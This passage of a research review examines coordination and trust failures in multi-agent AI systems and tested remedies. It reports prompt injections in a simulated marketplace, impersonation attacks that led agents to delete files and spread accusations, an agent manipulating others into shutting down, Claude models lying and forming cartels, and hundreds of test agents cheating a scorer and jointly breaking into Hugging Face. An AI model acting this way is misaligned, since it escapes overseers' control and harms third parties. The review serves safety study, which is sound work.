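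Changing the model made little difference. When Zhou and colleagues compared the same faulty runs, switching to another of the three models fixed 0.2% to 4.5% of failures, while switching to Flat fixed 19.3% to 27.0%. None of the three is a leading model, so a much stronger verifier might notice more of the gaps.

### When loops repair errors and when they entrench them

A loop gives agents another chance both to correct a mistake and to spread it. In the spread model, a loop raises δ, the correction rate, if it brings in a fresh observation, but raises ρ if it only returns earlier messages, because agents then receive the same claim again.

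In the website administration tasks, the worker repeatedly used a tool to look up tables, and this loop could repair an error. In 110 DeepSeek runs with the sequential or hierarchical workflow, the researchers deleted one tool result before it reached the worker. In 82 of these runs, the agents later received another table, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. All 28 runs without another table failed. When the researchers instead deleted the evidence handoff, which came after the lookups, no agent used the tool again and every run failed.

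The loop worked because each lookup went back to the website. In the forum, software repair and office tasks, the agents didn't try again to get evidence after losing a tool result, and none of those runs succeeded. So agents that have tools can still fail if the workflow gives them no reason to use those tools again.

Like a loop, a second route can limit the effect of an error if it splits off before the error occurs. When the evidence handoff failed, the Flat workflow's direct link still carried the original evidence, and its success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than in the other workflows. Flat's advantage was under one percentage point when the fault came earlier, because both of its routes then carried the same damaged information.

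Flat was much less effective against silent errors. Silent failures occurred in 16.6% of its runs, close to the sequential workflow's 17.6%. Because Flat prevented so many obvious failures, silent ones made up about half of its remaining failures.

Repeating a message can make things worse if the copy contains the same error. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a safeguard that asked for the evidence again whenever a check failed. In the sequential workflow, the safeguard rescued all 18 runs when only the first delivery was corrupt, and none when the repeats were corrupt too. The Flat workflow succeeded in both cases through its direct link, but failed in all 18 runs once that link also carried corrupt evidence.

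Shared records create the same risk over a longer period. In MetaGPT, later agents read the requirements, design and code that earlier agents produced. If a wrong assumption gets into the requirements, the design and the code may both depend on it. An agent that checks the code against the design will then find no conflict. To catch the error, it would have to go back to the user's request or to an outside source.

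Xie and colleagues use "consensus inertia" to describe errors becoming harder to correct, but their measurement doesn't quite show that this happens. They corrected an error at the second, fourth or sixth step and counted the rounds of contaminated work before the correction. The averages were 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds. That count will naturally be higher when the correction comes later, even if the error is no harder to correct. A better test would compare how often early and late corrections succeed.

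Yu and colleagues' results suggest that some kinds of repeated exchange between agents are safer than others. When every Qwen2.5-14B agent received the same false fact, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the fully connected workflow but only from 34% to 28% in the one with a feedback loop. The accuracy figures don't show whether the feedback corrected the error or the workflow relied less on the false fact to begin with.

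A team can reach the correct final answer even when its record contains errors. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, every Flat run with faulty evidence succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted wrong evidence at an intermediate step. The direct link kept the final answer correct but didn't correct that agent. If the team kept its notes for a later task, the false evidence could still be in them.

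## When do agents trust each other too much, or too little?

An agent that accepts everything other agents report will pass on their mistakes, but it gains nothing from working with them if it accepts none of their reports. Well-placed trust means relying heavily on sources that are usually right and very little on sources that are often wrong. Accepting a figure without checking it can therefore be sensible when it comes from one agent and careless when it comes from another.

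### Why one level of suspicion isn't enough

Suppose an agent repeatedly has to choose the faster of two routes. Its own guess is right 70% of the time. Colleague A's reports are right 90% of the time and colleague B's 50%, and each sends half of the reports. If the agent follows A's reports and uses its own guess when B reports, it will be right (90% + 70%) / 2 = 80% of the time.

Now suppose it treats both colleagues alike and follows any report with probability *t*. Its accuracy in percent is

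½(70 + 20*t*) + ½(70 − 20*t*) = 70

for every value of *t*. Trusting everyone costs 20 points on B's reports, trusting no one costs 20 points on A's, and anything in between costs something on both.

The losses cancel exactly only because of the numbers in this example. If A sent nine reports out of ten, trusting everyone would give 86% accuracy, compared with 88% for an agent that could tell the two sources apart. A fixed level of trust does little harm when nearly all the sources are reliable, but when they are mixed, the agent needs evidence about which ones to believe, such as a track record, a second report on the same fact or a check of its own.

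### A scout that lies

In August 2026, Anthropic tested whether models notice an unreliable source without being warned that one might exist. In each episode, a listener agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't observe. Four scripted scouts each report on part of that world, with some overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate about facts that matter to the decision.

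Anthropic compared the listener with two reference policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, even when they contradict each other. "Learn who lies" drops a scout as soon as its reports have contradicted those of two others. One contradiction isn't enough, because either of the two scouts could be the liar. The measure of a model's vigilance is how much of the gap between the policies it closes:

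share of gap recovered = (listener − trust everyone) / (learn who lies − trust everyone)

If the two policies scored 50% and 90%, for example, a listener that scored 70% would have recovered half the gap.

In the routing task, the newer Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

Judging by their decline, the Sonnet models made little use of the extra evidence that a frequent liar provides. If a scout lies in one report out of five, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that its first five reports are all true, which leaves the listener no contradiction to notice. A scout that lies in four reports out of five will almost certainly give itself away within two or three decisions, so a listener that learned from contradictions could ignore it for most of the episode.

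Anthropic concludes that its models understand in the abstract that sources can have their own incentives, but don't tend to act on this unless prompted. Running the same episodes with a warning about those incentives would test that explanation. If the Sonnet models then did as well as Mythos 5, that would show they already had the ability.

The test is also simpler than most real work because the other three scouts never make honest mistakes. A colleague that is right in 95% of its reports has a 1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54% chance of making at least one mistake in 15 reports. If every mistake contradicted two other sources, an agent following "learn who lies" would drop this colleague more than half the time. With fallible sources, an agent would do better to lower its trust gradually and raise it again when later reports prove correct.

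Mythos 5 also did best on Anthropic's hidden-profile tasks, where general suspicion would have hurt it, so it probably isn't just more suspicious than the other models. However, groups can also fail those tasks for other reasons.

### Agents buying from agents

Unlike Anthropic's scripted scout, a seller can often gain by lying. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated market they built at Microsoft, in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. Each customer wants either food from a Mexican restaurant or work from a contractor, and asks for one to three items plus one or two features, such as parking or live music. The customers and businesses are all invented. The smaller market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

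A shopping agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. Bansal and colleagues score each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, its value is $40. Buying it for $18 from a suitable restaurant gives a utility of $22. Buying it for $18 from a restaurant without the required parking gives −$18.

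Shopping agents did well when they could rely on what sellers told them. When the search showed them the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility. With an ordinary search, the leading models still beat a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right items, without any information about the other features. An agent that distrusted every seller would have lost this advantage.

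The researchers then had some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some claimed false credentials, such as a listing in the Michelin restaurant guide, or invented thousands of satisfied customers. Others warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The remaining two tactics were prompt injections, passages written to look like instructions to the model. The stronger one was disguised as an emergency alert telling shopping agents to avoid named competitors.

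The experiment measured the average number of payments, out of a possible three, that went to the manipulative business. This average was usually below one for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any tactic. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the strong prompt injection less well in the restaurant market, where its average was 1.6. The paper calls this a drop, though a successful manipulation should raise the number. Prompt injections often redirected every payment by GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also paid more to businesses with false credentials or invented popularity.

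This test measures only excessive trust. Utility depends on items, features and price, so a shopper loses nothing by ignoring every credential, even genuine ones. A customer choosing an electrician would want an agent that gave weight to a real licence and none to a fake one. A model that resists every credential in this market hasn't shown that it can do that. The manipulative text also appeared in descriptions that the shopper read before any conversation. A seller that falsely confirmed it had parking would have been a harder test, because the shopper needs that information and has to get it from the seller.

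Bansal and colleagues found a second weakness in every model they tested. Shopping agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed, but the ratio was only 4.5 for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

An agent loses nothing by taking the first offer if all the offers are equally good, but other results suggest that hasty choices can lower utility. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, total utility in the larger restaurant market fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents given a longer list contact more unsuitable sellers and then accept an early, poor offer. They didn't isolate that cause, and they ran GPT-5 with minimal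 reasoning.

A shopper that pays the first seller to reply also loses a chance to judge sources, because it never sees a second offer to compare with the first. Anthropic's listener, by contrast, could catch the lying scout because it received several reports on the same facts.

Agents in the market also had no history to learn from, because they didn't return to the same sellers and there were no reviews. A dishonest business therefore had no reputation to lose. Bansal and colleagues repeated each experiment five times, but the businesses were invented and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the differences between models are more informative than the exact payment rates.

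### Agents with email, files and a shared chat

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could do real damage by believing the wrong person. Twenty researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to make six agents misbehave, four running Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, and the researchers tested whether it would also obey other people.

Several failures arose because an agent judged a source by its name. On Discord, the chat service the agents used, anyone can change their display name, but each account keeps a permanent ID. One researcher took the display name of the owner of Ash, one of the Kimi agents. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. Its suspicion didn't carry over to a new private channel, where it accepted the same person as its owner. There it deleted its memory and configuration files on request and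 let the impostor reassign administrative access.

After the two weeks, a researcher used the same trick to tell Ash that a fictitious man was dangerous and that it should warn everyone. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole mailing list within minutes. It also tried to post it on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but its account was suspended. The case shows that an agent will spread an unchecked accusation, but not whether other agents would believe it.

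A source can also become unreliable after an agent has decided to trust it. Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and save a link to it in memory. The researcher later edited the document to add "holidays" with special rules. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, without being asked, which could have exposed Jarvis to the same instructions. Ash's early trust was understandable because it had helped write the document, but it didn't check who had changed the document since.

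Agents have sometimes accepted requests from peers that they would refuse from users.

One agent also judged another too harshly. Earlier in the study, a researcher had sent Ash a made-up password and asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it wiped its own email setup with the researcher's approval. It later described the episode on Moltbook. An agent from outside the study then put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for stealing credentials, even though the researcher had asked for the deletion and the email was still on the server.

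The best example of well-placed trust involved the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira. Doug had learned how to download research papers, and the researchers asked it to teach Mira. Mira tried Doug's command, noticed that the downloaded file was suspiciously small and found that the website had blocked the download. It told Doug, who suggested another address that worked. Mira used Doug's advice but tested each step, so it could recover when a method that worked on Doug's machine failed on its own. On another occasion, one of the two warned that a researcher was manipulating the other, and they agreed on a safety policy.

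Mira could check easily because a failed download is immediately visible, but the agents in CooperBench's trust paradox couldn't see each other's code.

*Agents of Chaos* looked for vulnerabilities and didn't estimate how often agents fail. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded by using a private channel, and they didn't record every failed attempt. The cases show that these failures can happen with real accounts and files, but not whether agents are too trusting on average.

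### Seven hundred agents join an attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research worked on it at OpenAI for six days.

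OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work alone and break into a program through one specified weakness. This was impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs. Some stuck agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for each other in a system they used to install software.

About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how the test was scored. Some of the 1,200 weren't active during the attack. Of the 533 agents that were active then and had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly.

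The agents sometimes trusted the board too much. Many believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted answers they had already worked out. One early agent told a newcomer that the scorer was strict, and the newcomer later organised hundreds of others to get around it. The mistake also came partly from the test's published description, which agents had read, but the many agents who repeated the belief had no independent evidence for it.

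Agents also had trouble identifying who had sent a message. After one accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, which let readers check that two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents published the keys needed for this check. However, one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Checking it could have confirmed who sent the message, but not whether the sender was right.

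One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. None replied, and it went ahead. Their silence was weak evidence of agreement, because most of them probably hadn't read the message by then.

### Peer influence or a shared inclination?

The agents' written reasoning suggests that their peers influenced them. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an example that OpenAI presented at a security conference in August, in which an agent reasoned that it should continue the attack and cited "peers doing it".

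Some agents also risked failing their own tests by running experiments that could benefit only the other agents, sometimes under pressure from agents acting as recruiters. But the sacrifice was often small, because recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, and many volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own chances. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments withdrew from it shortly before submitting its own answer, because it judged the risk to its score too high.

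On the other reading, the agents were already inclined to act this way. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The 1,200 were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had started, and probably the ones most willing to break the rules. They may have used their peers' example mainly as a justification. The agents that began the attack had no earlier attackers to copy, although a request on the board started the search for a way in.

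Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Agents may have joined because others were joining or because they now had a method that worked, and the timing fits both explanations. Agents running the same model with the same goal might well make the same choice after learning of the method, even if the others' choices didn't influence them. At least one agent refused after judging another's activity malicious, so joining wasn't automatic.

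An experiment could separate these explanations by giving stuck agents the same information about a method but telling only some of them that their peers were using it. Any difference in how many agents then used the method would measure the influence of the peers' example. Including agents that hadn't tried to cheat would show whether the example also influences agents not already inclined to break rules.

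Peer influence and prior inclination probably both contributed. Prior inclination explains which agents reached the board, but it doesn't easily explain why agents with different tasks accepted assignments from strangers there. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with one organiser.

The evidence about why the agents acted is weaker than the evidence about what they did. An agent's written reasoning may justify a choice without having caused it. METR also had too much material to read by hand, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model's analysis often reflected the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and copies of it made up about 5% of the agents involved. The rest ran an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI hadn't intended to release, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, so the participation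 rate may not apply to agents in ordinary use.

### Training agents to take orders

According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents as subordinates, who carry out tasks an orchestrator assigns, was an important reason they deferred to one another. That training is useful in a team with a legitimate orchestrator, but on the message board anyone could write something that looked like an assignment. A researcher also told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why they followed requests from the board. METR didn't investigate this.

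The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company that trained the agents, and the published accounts don't compare the model with a version that lacked this training. Another developer's models offer only a rough comparison. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated through public code repositories across separate test runs. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subordinate agents too, but says this is unconfirmed. If it doesn't, something other than this training can also cause the behaviour.

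Training agents to resist their peers can make them trust other agents too little. Anderson reports that Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this to two kinds of training, one specific to business and the other meant to make models resistant to hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without either kind. Because Anthropic removed both, the result doesn't show how much of the hostility came from learning to distrust other agents.

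## Which remedies have been tested?

Many remedies for coordination failures change several things at once, like Anthropic's removal of two kinds of training. If a remedy removes a failure, that is evidence for the supposed cause only if the remedy didn't also change something else, such as how much computation the agents had. In one of the cleaner tests, Li and colleagues forced agents in hidden-profile tasks to disclose their information, which nearly eliminated the errors.

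### Clearer roles and repeated reviews

Cemri and colleagues tried to fix two of the systems they had studied. In ChatDev, the simulated software company, the product chief sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive had agreed. The researchers rewrote the prompts so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and told reviewer agents to look for unusual cases specific to the task. They also tried a new workflow that sent work back for revision until the technology chief confirmed that it satisfied every review or the maximum number of rounds was reached.

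In AG2, a student agent and an assistant that can run Python solve maths problems together. One remedy gave them a better organised prompt with a section on verifying the answer. The other replaced them with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and let only the verifier end the conversation.

| System and test | Original | New prompts | New workflow or team |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
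| ChatDev, HumanEval (short coding problems) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, 200 maths problems | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, 200 maths problems | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

ChatDev's score rose from 8 to 13 of the 32 programs, the 15.6-point gain that Cemri and colleagues highlight. Their main text credits a step that checks the program against the task's high-level objective, but the appendix describes a loop that ends when the chief technology officer agent approves the work. That loop adds both checking and more attempts. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to test a version that sends work back equally often without a review.

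The five extra programs could also be due to chance. Even if the loop fixed five programs and broke none, a change with no real effect would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, about 6% of the time (2 × ½⁵).

HumanEval is less like the tasks that the repairs were based on. The loop gained only 1.9 points there, but the original system had failed only 10.4% of the problems. The loop removed a similar share of failures on HumanEval (1.9/10.4 ≈ 18%) and on the small programs (15.6/75 ≈ 21%). The repair may therefore work on other coding tasks, but a 1.9-point gain is too small to be sure.

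The AG2 results are firmer because the researchers ran each version six times. With GPT-4o, both repairs beat the original (p = 0.03). With GPT-4, the new prompt gained 5 points, but the new team gained less than one, which could easily be chance (p = 0.4). The benefit of dividing roles differently may therefore depend on the model.

Besides asking for verification, the successful AG2 prompt told the agents what to answer if a problem lacked necessary data, to put only numbers in the final answer, and to breathe deeply before checking. Some of these instructions would probably help a single agent too. The repair experiments had no single-agent baseline, so they can't show how much of any gain came from better coordination.

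Fewer failure labels do not always mean more correct answers. Cemri and colleagues conclude from the LLM judge's labels that, in both systems, changing the team or workflow works better than changing the prompts. But in AG2, the new prompt had the higher success rate, clearly with GPT-4 and barely with GPT-4o.

A more explicit request from the user didn't always help either. When asked for a Wordle game with a daily word, ChatDev wrote a program with a fixed word list. It did so again after the request ruled out a fixed list.

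### Better prompts for coding pairs

Khatua and colleagues developed their CooperBench prompt by watching pairs of agents fail and adding a rule for each problem. Many agents had treated coordination as optional, so the researchers explained in the prompt that an evaluation would merge and test the agents' work. Vague messages had led to overlapping edits, so the researchers asked for exact line numbers. They banned the comments some agents left to mark where a partner should insert code, because these caused conflicts too. They also required a final status message.

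The researchers report that agents then began to coordinate earlier and made fewer overlapping edits. But they call the overall improvement marginal, and its size is unknown because they give no success rates for the earlier prompts. All their published results use the final prompt, so the low scores for pairs already include any benefit from it.

The researchers conclude that most errors come from coordination problems, not from the wording of the prompt. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because their rules mostly covered where to edit. They don't report trying a prompt that required agents to confirm what the code should do.

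In CooperBench, pairs of agents that sent a plan in the first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. The study didn't assign early planning at random, so the pairs that planned early may have differed in other ways. Fewer conflicts also didn't mean more working programs.

### Commitments that a partner can check

Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents should back up their promises with something a partner can verify, such as a pasted function signature, an agreed insertion point or a test of the combined code. They haven't tested these ideas.

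The Jinja2 failure suggests that a pasted signature may not be enough, because the partner also has to compare it with what the program needs. Agent B sent A a list of the function's inputs, including the wrong default, but A didn't object.

The pasted signature must also match the code. In another CooperBench task, an agent reported that it had added two options to a class, but the merged code contained only one. An agent could just as easily paste a signature that it meant to write but didn't. Software could prevent this by copying the signature directly from the agent's code.

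Running the combined code would be a stronger check, because it would have exposed the missing option whatever the agents said. The closest evidence is that GPT-5.5 pairs did better when they could share code through Git, but some or all of that improvement may have come from the newer model.

### Checking claims before they spread

As a remedy for error cascades, Xie and colleagues tested software that inspects every message between agents. It splits each message into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. A claim that follows from the confirmed ones passes. If a claim contradicts them, the software returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite.

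Speed mode forwards uncertain claims with a warning. Balanced mode verifies those from influential agents, such as the one that makes the final decision, and Strict mode verifies all uncertain claims. GPT-4o-mini does the verification using a knowledge base that the researchers built.

The researchers planted a false claim in teams running on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, either stating it plainly or disguising it as company policy or an urgent security fix. The tasks covered data analysis, maths and general knowledge. The token counts and times in the table are averages over runs that gave a usable result without the false claim.

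| Defence | Result free of the claim | Usable and free of the claim | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 s |
| AGrail, which checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 s |
| A guard that checks message routes | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 s |

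In its lightest mode, the software prevented final infection in 89% of runs on average. The paper's abstract presents this figure as a minimum, but eight of the 27 combinations of framework, presentation and mode fell below it. The lowest was 58.3%, for LangGraph in Speed mode with the claim disguised as policy.

Plain claims also raise the averages, because they rarely reached the final result even without a defence. When they are excluded, the averages are 86% for Speed, 90% for Balanced and 93% for Strict, compared with 6% when agents reviewed their own output. Without a defence, disguised claims reached the final result in 77% to 100% of runs on these frameworks, depending on the task.

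AGrail and the route guard also stopped most false claims, but they usually prevented the team from producing anything usable, so counting only infections would greatly overstate how well they worked.

When parts of the software were switched off so that it could detect a false claim but not block it or send it back, only 3.1% of results were free of the claim, about the same as with no defence (2.2%). This version used about 35,000 tokens, nearly five times as many as an undefended team, so detection and extra computation alone don't explain why the full software worked. The result supports the diagnosis that errors spread because agents build on whatever claims reach them.

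The software was tested on problems close to the one it was designed for. Every error was planted, and the researchers used the same kinds of task and disguise as when they demonstrated the attack. The software might do much worse on honest mistakes that its knowledge base doesn't cover. If it mistakenly confirmed a false claim, it would also accept later claims that followed from that one. Because it checks only what agents say, it can't detect a decisive fact that none of them mentions.

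Balanced mode also relies on a guess about which agents are influential. REPA, Yu and colleagues' method for predicting how errors spread, might help with this, but the two haven't been tested together.

### Changing only the structure

Teams often differ in what information they have and in how they are organised, so a better score may have little to do with coordination. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate these two effects. They define the coordination layer as the choice of agents, who can message whom, who decides, when agents wait for each other, and how the system combines their outputs. A developer could change this layer while keeping the model and its information the same.

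One study compared five agent configurations on 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Every agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools, the same prompt template and no web search. All the events were decided after the model's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorised the outcomes.

Forecasts allow a more detailed diagnosis than right-or-wrong answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. It splits into three parts:

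Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Here reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, so a low value is good. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Uncertainty depends only on the events.

If half of all events happen, a team that always predicts 50% scores 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Another team predicts 100% for events that happen 75% of the time and 0% for events that happen 25% of the time. It scores 0.0625 − 0.0625 + 0.25, which is also 0.25. The teams need different remedies because the first doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, while the second does but is overconfident.

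Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted how each configuration would affect reliability and resolution, and three of their five predictions were correct. If each prediction had a 50% chance of being correct by luck, at least three would be correct half the time. No difference between two configurations remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Total computation also varied with the configuration, according to the abstract, although the introduction says that the token budget per question was constant. The design controls information better than most comparisons do, but it hasn't yet shown that a developer can predict a team's failures from its structure. The same configurations are now forecasting future events with web search, which should provide a more independent test.

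Nechepurenko and Shuvalov partly justify this approach by citing MAST as showing that 79% of failures come from specification and coordination, but this evidence is also weaker than it looks. The figure matches the sum of the system design and inter-agent groups in MAST's earlier version, and not all of those failures involve coordination.

### Training on recorded failures

*ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) turns failures from MAST-Data into training questions. Each question asks what another agent knew or needed, and what the acting agent should have done. One is based on a Spotify login failure and asks what the supervisor should have provided instead of a password.

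Only 39 of the 242 traces examined could be turned into such questions, although all were labelled as inter-agent misalignment. AG2's maths traces were excluded from the start because the other "agent" only ran code. This suggests that many of the failures in MAST's inter-agent group don't involve misunderstanding a partner, or at least that the traces don't show it clearly enough. Training agents to understand their partners would probably leave many of these failures unfixed.

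The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on the 39 questions for 200 steps. For comparison, they trained another copy on existing coordination questions and left a third untrained. All three versions passed the same two of 28 questions from a different agent system. The training had barely changed the model's weights, so the experiment can't show whether such training works. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim to have reduced failures.

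The scoring would have been a problem even with stronger training. It used ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, and rewarded any score above 0.2. If the correct answer were "an access token, not the account password", the opposite answer, "the account password, not an access token", would share three of seven words in order and score 0.43. That would earn the training reward and also pass the final test's stricter threshold of 0.4.

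Training agents to work together has had more success in simulated settings. Tessera and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps in their survival game, and the agents matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on coordination. The maps changed every episode, so the agents learned more than a single map, but the result doesn't show that their coordination would carry over outside the game. Ishfaq and Melo also cite methods that improved cooperation through reinforcement learning, with rewards from environments built for that purpose.

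AI companies may also be training their models this way. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that they would, but did not test this with an experiment. At the time, the prompt for Anthropic's research tool specified the agents' roles and how many to start. Epoch AI expected models to learn to make these choices themselves, much as newer models no longer need to be told to think step by step.

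Such training could also have side effects. OpenAI thinks it encouraged agents to defer to each other in the Hugging Face attack. A test of this remedy would need to include harmful requests from other agents as well as useful ones.

### Do stronger models remove the problem?

Newer models sometimes coordinate much better without a special remedy. Mythos 5 did far better than the other Claude models on Anthropic's hidden-profile tasks. When Anthropic's swarms built a game, the choice of model mattered more than the choice among three prompts. But companies don't publish everything that changes between models, so the improvement could come from greater general ability, training agents to work together, or both.

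General ability alone doesn't seem to be enough to prevent coordination failures. In the original CooperBench runs, GPT-5 pairs kept 64% of the model's solo success rate after adjustment for task difficulty. Qwen3-30B, by far the weakest coder, kept 68%, although its solo score was so low that it had little room to fall. Khatua and colleagues found the worst result, 46%, for MiniMax-M2, a mid-ranking coder. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, still did much worse in pairs than alone.

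The few available comparisons don't consistently show that remedies help stronger models less, as we would expect if coordination failures were becoming less of a problem as models improve. AG2's three-agent team helped GPT-4o more than the older GPT-4. The controller that Babu and colleagues added to hidden-profile discussions also seemed to help DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, a great deal.

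## How are these results measured, and how far can they be trusted?

Many of the reported differences between teams, or between a team and a single agent, are 2 to 15 percentage points. Better coordination can produce a difference of that size, but so can chance, extra computation, a lenient judge or a faulty test.

### Five kinds of evidence

| Measure | Example | What it detects | What it misses |
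|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | Tests on merged code | Whether the team's work succeeded | Why a run failed, and mistakes that happened not to matter |
| Process measures | Share of pull requests merged | Duplicated or abandoned work | Whether the work was any good |
| Judged traces | A model labels each failed run | Broken promises, unanswered questions | Unstated assumptions, and errors the judge would make too |
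| Injected faults | Deleting a message | What a known error does to the team | How often such errors arise naturally |
| Scripted partners | A scout that lies at a fixed rate | How one agent responds to known behaviour | How two agents adapt to each other |

Process measures such as message counts are easy to misread because activity can look like cooperation. In *AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark of long shared tasks such as construction and trading, GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages of the four main models (44 per task) but came third in success rate, at 36%. The benchmark also scores how effectively agents collaborate, but every failed task scores zero, even if the team coordinated well and failed for some other reason.

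A detailed error log from a multi-agent system may not measure coordination. *When Agents Fail to Act* (Huang, Malwe and Wang, 2026) studied three agents that read invoices, query a database and reconcile payments. It sorted errors into twelve categories, with four types of failed call for each of three tools. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, failed to call the database update tool properly in 881 of 990 tasks with images, while the 32B version made no errors. No category covers handoffs between agents. If an agent never updated the database because another agent had sent it nothing to record, the error would still count as a tool failure.

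Simulated partners let researchers keep one side of a conversation fairly steady. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that had to fix a phone problem when only a simulated customer could operate the phone. Success was 18 points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini than when the agent controlled everything itself. Guiding someone else was clearly harder, but part of the drop may have occurred because the agents working alone also received a written summary of the problem and the criteria for success.

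### How large a gap can chance produce?

*How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) measures how far apart two setups can score when there is no reason for them to differ. It uses the retail tasks in τ²-bench, where a customer-service agent handles requests such as returns and changes to orders. The agent has 13 tools for reading and changing a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and must follow the shop's policy. A second model plays the customer. The agent passes if the database ends up in the right state and the customer has received any required information.

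Claude Haiku 4.5 played both roles and attempted each of 100 tasks twice. After a failed first attempt, the software saved the agent's last three tool calls as warnings for the next one. The researchers compared three setups:

- With "no coordination", the second agent never saw the warnings.
- With "pull", it received a summary of them at the start.
- With "intercept", the software added a warning to a tool's response whenever the agent repeated a failed call exactly.

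There were no warnings during the first attempt, so all three setups should have done equally well. In a separate check of ten tasks, the opening requests were byte-for-byte identical.

Since every setup faced the same tasks, the researchers could compare them in pairs. A setup wins a task if it passes and the other fails, and the two tie if they both pass or both fail. The gap is then

gap = (wins − losses) / tasks

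Comparing both setups on the same tasks prevents one from looking better because it got easier tasks. The sign test leaves out ties and gives the probability that a fair coin would split the remaining tasks at least as unevenly.

| First attempts only | First run: wins, losses, ties | Gap | Second run: wins, losses, ties | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull against intercept | 27, 9, 64 | +18 | 18, 21, 61 | −3 |
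| No coordination against intercept | 21, 11, 68 | +10 | 13, 13, 74 | 0 |
| Pull against no coordination | 18, 10, 72 | +8 | 15, 18, 67 | −3 |

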